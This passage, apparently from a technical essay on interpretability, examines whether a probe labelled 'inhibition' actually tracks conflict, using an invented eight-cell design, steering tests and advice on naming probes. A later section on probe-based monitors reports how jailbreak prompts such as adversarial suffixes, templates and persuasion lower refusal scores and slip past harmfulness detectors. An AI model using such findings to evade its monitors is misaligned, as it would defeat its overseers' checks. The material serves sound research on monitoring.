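| Yes | Yes | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The usual contrast compares the bottom score in the "withholds" column, 1.0, with the top score in the "answers" column, 0. The difference of 1.0 looks like a clean measurement of inhibition. All eight scores follow the formula

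s = 0.1W + 0.5C + 0.2P + 0.2WC.

Half of the difference therefore comes from the competing answer by itself, and 0.2 comes from the warning. Withholding adds 0.1 when nothing competes with "pass" and 0.3 when something does, so the interaction between W and C is 0.2.

If the probe detects inhibition of a competing response, its output should show an interaction between W and C. A stopping process is needed only when the rule says to stop a response and that response is strong enough to require it, and the product WC equals 1 only in those cells. A probe that detected the instruction to pass, or the preparation of the word "pass", should respond to W by the same amount for grass and for paint. One that detected conflict should respond to C whether or not the model withheld anything, and one that detected readiness should respond to P.

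"Inhibition" therefore describes at most 0.3 of the 1.0, and the evidence for it is clearest for 0.2. If each cell counts as one example, the score's AUROC is 11/16, or about 0.69, both for whether the model withholds an answer and for whether there was a warning. Its AUROC for whether there was a strong competitor is 1, because all four scores with a competitor (0.5 to 1.0) are higher than all four without one (0 to 0.3). "Conflict" would be a better name for this probe, even though the researcher trained it on prompts chosen to represent inhibition.

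An interaction this small takes a lot of data to measure. If the standard deviation within each cell is 0.5 and there are n independent prompts per cell, the standard error is 0.5√(2/n) both for the usual contrast and for the interaction averaged over the two warning conditions. With 50 prompts per cell, the standard error is 0.1, so the usual contrast is ten standard errors from zero and the interaction is two. Measuring the interaction with the same relative precision as the usual contrast would take 25 times as many prompts, though matching the questions across cells would reduce the noise.

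The interaction also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose withholding adds one unit to an internal quantity and a competitor adds two, with no interaction, but the score is the square of the total. The four cells without a warning would score 0 (neither), 1 (withholding only), 4 (competitor only) and 9 (both), so withholding would appear to add 1 without a competitor and 5 with one. The researcher should at least report the raw linear score, since the logistic function compresses values near 0 and 1 and can create or hide an interaction.

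The same design can train a new probe. Let h̄ with two subscripts be the average activation for given values of W and C, with equal numbers of warned and unwarned prompts. The direction

w = (h̄₁₁ − h̄₀₁) − (h̄₁₀ − h̄₀₀)

cancels anything that W, C or P adds by the same amount in every cell. It keeps what appears only when the model withholds a strong answer. The new direction could still overlap with the model's vector for conflict, so it would need the same test on new prompts.

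### What steering would add

Steering could show whether the direction does what its name implies. If it inhibits answers, adding it to prompts that allow an answer should suppress different answers, such as "green", "cold" or "seven". Subtracting it when the rule requires a pass should make the model give the answer it would give without the rule. A direction that merely promotes the word "pass" would also make "green" less likely, so a drop in the expected answer's probability isn't enough to show inhibition.

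The probabilities of the other words can separate these two effects. In an invented example, the model gives "green" a probability of 0.8, "white" 0.1 and "pass" 0.1. Steering could multiply the weight of "pass" by 16 or divide the weight of "green" by 16, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

| | "green" | "white" | "pass" | Ratio of "green" to "white" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8 |
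| Steering promotes "pass" | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 8 |
| Steering inhibits "green" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

In both cases "green" becomes less likely and "pass" more likely. The ratio of "green" to "white" falls only if steering acts on the obvious answer itself. The experiment should also replace "pass" with "skip" or an arbitrary letter in some prompts, and leave out any mention of passing in others. A direction for inhibition should still weaken the obvious answer in these prompts.

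Jayabahu's steering results show why the answers need to vary. In the instructed Gemma model, steering with the mixed-trained direction changed the share of truthful answers only when the secret bit was 1. Jayabahu notes that adding the same vector on every trial can't distinguish a push towards one particular answer from a change in how the model uses the truth.

Steering strength also needs a control, since many directions will disrupt a reply if the push is strong enough. Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at a strength that changes the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by a fixed amount, and they include a random direction at the same strength. They caution that two directions with equal effects on neutral text may still disrupt a task by different amounts.

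They tried to make models abstain by steering them towards "unknown" on factual questions. On questions the models had got wrong, abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points where the wrong answers varied from sample to sample, but by only 2 to 5 points where the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. If steering along a direction suppresses mainly weak answers, it may be lowering confidence or favouring "I don't know". An inhibition study should therefore test obvious answers and weak ones separately.

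A test of an "inhibition" probe should also cover different kinds of answer, because a direction that stops the model from saying colour words but not numbers would need a narrower name. Khindkar and Povarova, for example, found that the direction for refusing harmful requests lay 75 degrees from the one for refusing system-prompt questions.

### Why steering does not settle what the score means

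Suppose all of these steering tests succeed. The score can still respond to something else when the probe reads ordinary prompts. Let c be the vector that conflict adds to an activation and k the vector that a stopping process adds, with both of length 1 and at right angles. If the probe is w = c + k, adding w to the activations supplies k, which stops the answer. But a prompt with conflict and no stopping contains only c, and its score is

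w·c = (c + k)·c = 1.

That is half the score of 2 for a prompt with both. Steering shows the effect of adding w to the model's activations, but not which features of a natural prompt give the activation a large component along w.

Results from real models are consistent with the algebra. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best directions for steering differed from the best ones for probing. Donnelly and colleagues' evaluation direction steered their model even on prompts where the direction scored close to chance as a probe.

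Failed steering is just as hard to interpret. The probe may detect a by-product of inhibition that later layers don't use, so its score could accurately indicate inhibition without causing it. The researcher may also have steered at the wrong layer or strength. A label such as "inhibition" usually implies both a causal claim about the direction, which steering supports, and a claim about what its score tracks, which the eight-cell test supports.

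### Factors that cannot be fully separated

A language model always produces a next token, so it can't withhold an answer without writing something else, even if that is only the token that ends its turn. Withholding an answer therefore always means preparing another reply. Varying that reply ("pass", "skip", a letter) keeps the probe's score from depending on one word, but no prompt can remove the preparation itself.

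The three factors may also change one another. A model that reads a warning may favour "green" less strongly from the start, just as people in a stopping experiment may wait to see whether a signal is coming, so P would weaken C. The researcher can detect this by measuring the probability of the obvious answer before the prompt gives the rule, with and without the warning. Correcting for it would require matching questions on a probability that the warning has changed.

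Conflict is the hardest factor to hold constant. When the shape allows an answer, the rule supports the obvious answer, and only the remark about other players favours "pass". When the shape calls for a pass, the rule opposes the obvious answer. The conflict may therefore be stronger in the cells that should require inhibition, and the interaction of 0.2 could reflect this stronger conflict rather than a stopping process.

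Failures could help separate conflict from successful stopping. If a model writes "green" after a circle, it has faced the stronger conflict but hasn't stopped the answer. A probe that measures conflict should still score high on these prompts, while one that measures successful stopping should score lower. However, the model may have failed because it overlooked the shape, in which case it faced less conflict too. Asking it afterwards to name the shape would identify some of those cases. Large models may also make too few errors for this comparison.

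Some researchers would count resolving any conflict as inhibition, because the model gives only one of the two competing replies. By that broader definition, part of the 0.5 for conflict might also count as inhibition. Researchers should state their definition before collecting scores, since they could otherwise stretch "inhibition" to fit whatever the probe turns out to measure.

### When prediction is enough

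A probe score that tracks conflict or layout rather than inhibition can still be useful for monitoring if it reliably flags the replies that need attention. For that to hold, conflict or layout must stay correlated with those replies wherever people use the monitor.

For example, suppose a monitor flags any prompt that the invented probe scores above 0.6. Of 1,000 prompts, 100 involve withholding a strong answer after a warning and score 1.0, while the other 900 have none of the three factors and score 0. The monitor makes no mistakes. Now suppose the probe stays the same, but 100 of those 900 prompts are replaced by prompts with a warning and a strong competitor that the model answers anyway. These score 0.7, so the monitor raises 100 false alarms and only half of its flags are correct.

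Real probes can fail in the same way. On Klein's restaurant reviews where opinions of the food and service disagreed, the most accurate service probes for Qwen had AUROCs of only 0.44 to 0.69. The most accurate toxicity probes scored below 0.5 on the corresponding test, tending to rank harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people above toxic comments that mentioned neither group. Devbunova's layout-based probe likewise stopped working when ordinary requests appeared in benchmark format.

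Refusal and harmfulness agree on most ordinary prompts, but the agreement is least reliable on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues examined three kinds of successful jailbreak. Prompts with adversarial suffixes or special templates generally lowered the refusal score, but the harmfulness score sometimes remained high. A monitor that used the refusal score to find harmful requests would miss many of these prompts.

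Some persuasion prompts made the models represent the request as harmless, and the detector based on the harmfulness score caught 41.6% of successful persuasion attacks in Llama 2, 65% in Llama 3 and 75% in Qwen2. It caught every successful template attack in the two Llama models but only 53.5% in Qwen2.

A monitor justified only by its predictions needs regular tests on recent data from its actual use, including cases where the likely confounds are present without the target, or the target without the confounds. Accurate prediction alone doesn't justify saying that a model "inhibited" an answer on a particular occasion, or trying to change the model's behavior by altering the probe's direction.

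### A rule for naming a probe

A probe's name should come with the contrast used to train it, the read position, and the plausible interpretations that the tests haven't excluded. Klein similarly recommends that anyone claiming a direction measures a concept name the likely confounds and report how the score responds to each. Passing those tests is necessary to support the claim but doesn't prove it.

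Before the eight-cell test, the researcher would describe the invented probe as the difference between passing on a question with an obvious answer after a warning and answering an open question without a warning, measured at the last template token in layer 20. The researcher would not yet have ruled out conflict, readiness to withhold, or preparation of the word "pass" as explanations for the score. After the test, the researcher could add that the score mainly follows conflict, with a smaller contribution from withholding. It would then be fair to call it a "conflict score" for short, but not an "inhibition score".

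The 2024 refusal direction would be described as the difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions, taken at a template token after the instruction and selected for its effect on refusal. The description would also note that harmfulness and the decision to refuse were not separated. This is longer than "refusal direction", but it includes both readings.

A description of the contrast has to include the exact wording, and a description of the read position has to include the layer and any averaging over tokens. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* tried 12 versions of a published method, all consistent with its description, that differed in details such as which layers counted and which tokens were averaged. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other factor. In the paper's main analysis, which kept those details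 fixed, the choice of model accounted for 0.8%.
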